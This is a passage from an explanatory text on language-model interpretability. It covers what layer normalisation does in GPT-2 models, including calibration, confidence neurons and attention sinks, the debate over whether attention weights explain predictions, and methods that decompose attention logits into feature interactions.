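Some researchers had blamed layer normalisation for much of this error. But the estimates were no better without it on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small had to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. The remaining nonlinear parts, such as the softmax in attention and the activation functions, must therefore be able to cause similar errors by themselves.

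Removing or replacing normalisation can still simplify other calculations. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) replaced layer normalisation with Dynamic Tanh in a very small language model so that they could compute how the model's internal features affect each other. Yet an exact explanation of an altered model may be wrong for the original. Heimersheim says it is unknown whether findings from a model without layer normalisation carry over to the model it came from.

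### What layer normalisation was doing

The altered models were more confident than the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, which is roughly like going from an even choice among 17 tokens to one among 13. The expected calibration error rose to 0.034.

Baroni and colleagues report the original model's calibration error as 0.0019, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. This value is outside the interval, so it is probably a misprint for 0.019. If so, the error rose by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 18.

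A few "confidence neurons" in the last feed-forward layer partly explain this. These neurons have large outgoing weights but affect all token scores almost equally, so they hardly change which token ranks first. Like the second head in the example, they lengthen the final vector. Normalisation then divides by a larger number, which shrinks the differences between scores. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.88. Halving both scores lowers it to 0.73.

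When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activation of each of the top three confidence neurons with its average, the loss rose in the original GPT-2 Medium but didn't change in the model without layer normalisation. The neurons also had much less effect in the fine-tuned control than in the original, so fine-tuning alone had weakened them. Baroni and colleagues think other causes also contributed to the overconfidence.

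In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, several times that of other tokens. Without layer normalisation, its length stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that gave at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55% to 45%, so very long vectors can explain only some of these attention sinks.

Baroni and colleagues conclude that layer normalisation can't play a substantial role in language modelling. Their results support this for ordinary text and models of this size, because a GPT-2 model can predict such text almost as well without it. Layer normalisation therefore seems to matter mainly as an aid to training. But the original models did use it at inference to adjust their confidence and limit errors on unusual text. The altered models also had to learn to keep their vectors at similar lengths, so their weights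 took over part of normalisation's role.

The experiment doesn't show that these models could have trained without normalisation from the start. Partly altered models were unstable, and some runs failed when the gradients exploded. Baroni and colleagues also didn't test models newer or larger than GPT-2 XL.

### Attention weights as explanations

Attention seems easier to interpret than normalisation because its weights are visible. But if a network classifies a film review as negative and places most of its attention weight on the word "waste", that weight alone does not show that the word caused the decision.

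Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show how important each word is to a prediction. They used recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then average the hidden states with one attention layer. They first compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance. One is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other is how much the prediction changes when the word is left out.

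The table shows how well the rankings agree, measured by Kendall's $\tau$. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. If there are no ties, 0.37 means that 68.5% of word pairs are in the same order. The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging. The values for the first three datasets are for one of the two classes, and the other class has similar values.

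| Dataset | Recurrent, gradient | Recurrent, word left out | Separate words, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The difference between the two kinds of network may explain the weak agreement. In a recurrent network, the hidden state at "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words, and their hidden states contain information about "waste". A weight on one position therefore applies to information about several words.

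Jain and Wallace then looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. For one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either word is misleading.

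Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a milder conclusion in *Is Attention Interpretable?* by changing the attention weights of trained text classifiers. Larger weights tended to matter more to the prediction, but gradients often identified the important weights better than size did.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace changed the weights directly and separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation needn't be the only possible one.

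Giving every position the same weight tests whether a network needs attention. On the hockey and baseball posts, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) only from 0.942 to 0.934. Changing the weights on that task can't reveal much about attention, because the network does nearly as well without it. For diabetes diagnoses, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention mattered more.

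Then they trained a second network to make the same predictions as the first with different attention weights. For each text, its loss was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_2, \hat y_1) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, \alpha_1)$$

The first term measures the difference between the two networks' predictions, and the second measures the difference between their attention weights. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the attention weights further apart. On all four datasets used for this test, Wiegreffe and Pinter found networks with clearly different attention and about the same classification quality. These networks were harder to find than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested, but this stricter test still supported Jain and Wallace's central concern.

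Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights identify words that are relevant to the task, they should help this network too. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
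| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights worked best on three of the four datasets and practically tied on the fourth. On the review datasets, the alternative weights did much worse than equal weights, even though the network that produced them classified reviews about as well as the original. Trained attention therefore contains information about which words matter for the task. But the test uses a different network, so it can't show which words the original network relied on.

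The two sides disagree less about the results than about what an explanation should do. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which describes how the network reached its answer. Jain and Wallace's results don't change the fact that attention weights can provide plausible explanations, but both papers give reason for caution about treating the weights as faithful ones.

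Researchers still use attention weights to explain predictions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case, and uses the model's attention to each sentence as a partial explanation of its predictions. The researchers also removed the sentences with the most attention and checked how the predictions changed. This is better evidence than the weights alone because it tests whether the predictions depend on those sentences.

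### Why a head attends where it does

Attention weights are even harder to interpret in a large language model, because it has many layers and after the first few, each position already contains information from other tokens. A weight shows how much a head takes from a position, but not what information it takes or why it attends to that position.

Recent work addresses the choice of position by splitting the attention logits into parts. Suppose the normalised vector at the query position is a sum of features, $\sum_m a_m f_m$, where each $f_m$ is a direction that represents some property and $a_m$ is its strength. Write the vector at the key position as $\sum_n b_n f_n$. The attention logit is then

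$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_m\sum_n a_m b_n\,(W_Q f_m)^\top (W_K f_n)$$

Each term belongs to one pair of features, so the terms show which properties of the two tokens produced the logit.

The flip-flop task shows how this could explain an error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "read" in the query and "write" in the key together add 4 to the logit, while position features add 5 for recent tokens. An old "write" then gets a logit of 4 and a recent "ignore" gets 5, so the head attends to the wrong token. The separate terms show that the head gives too much importance to recency, whereas the attention weights would show only where it attends.

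*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, explains attention patterns through feature interactions and adds the results to attribution graphs, which map how features inside a model influence each other and the output. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the signals that earlier parts of the model write into tokens and that cause later heads to attend to those tokens. These signals occupy only a few of each token vector's many dimensions.

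*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components. In large language models, the method found components for categories of meaning and for binding, which links items that belong together.

These explanations depend on how well the features describe the model. If each token has 50 active features, a single logit has 2,500 terms, and the explanation is useful only if a few of them dominate. Researchers often find features by training a separate network to reconstruct the model's activations, and whatever it fails to reconstruct is missing from the explanation. The formula is exact for the vectors after layer normalisation, but if another feature makes the original vector longer, normalisation shrinks every $a_m$ and so changes all the terms.
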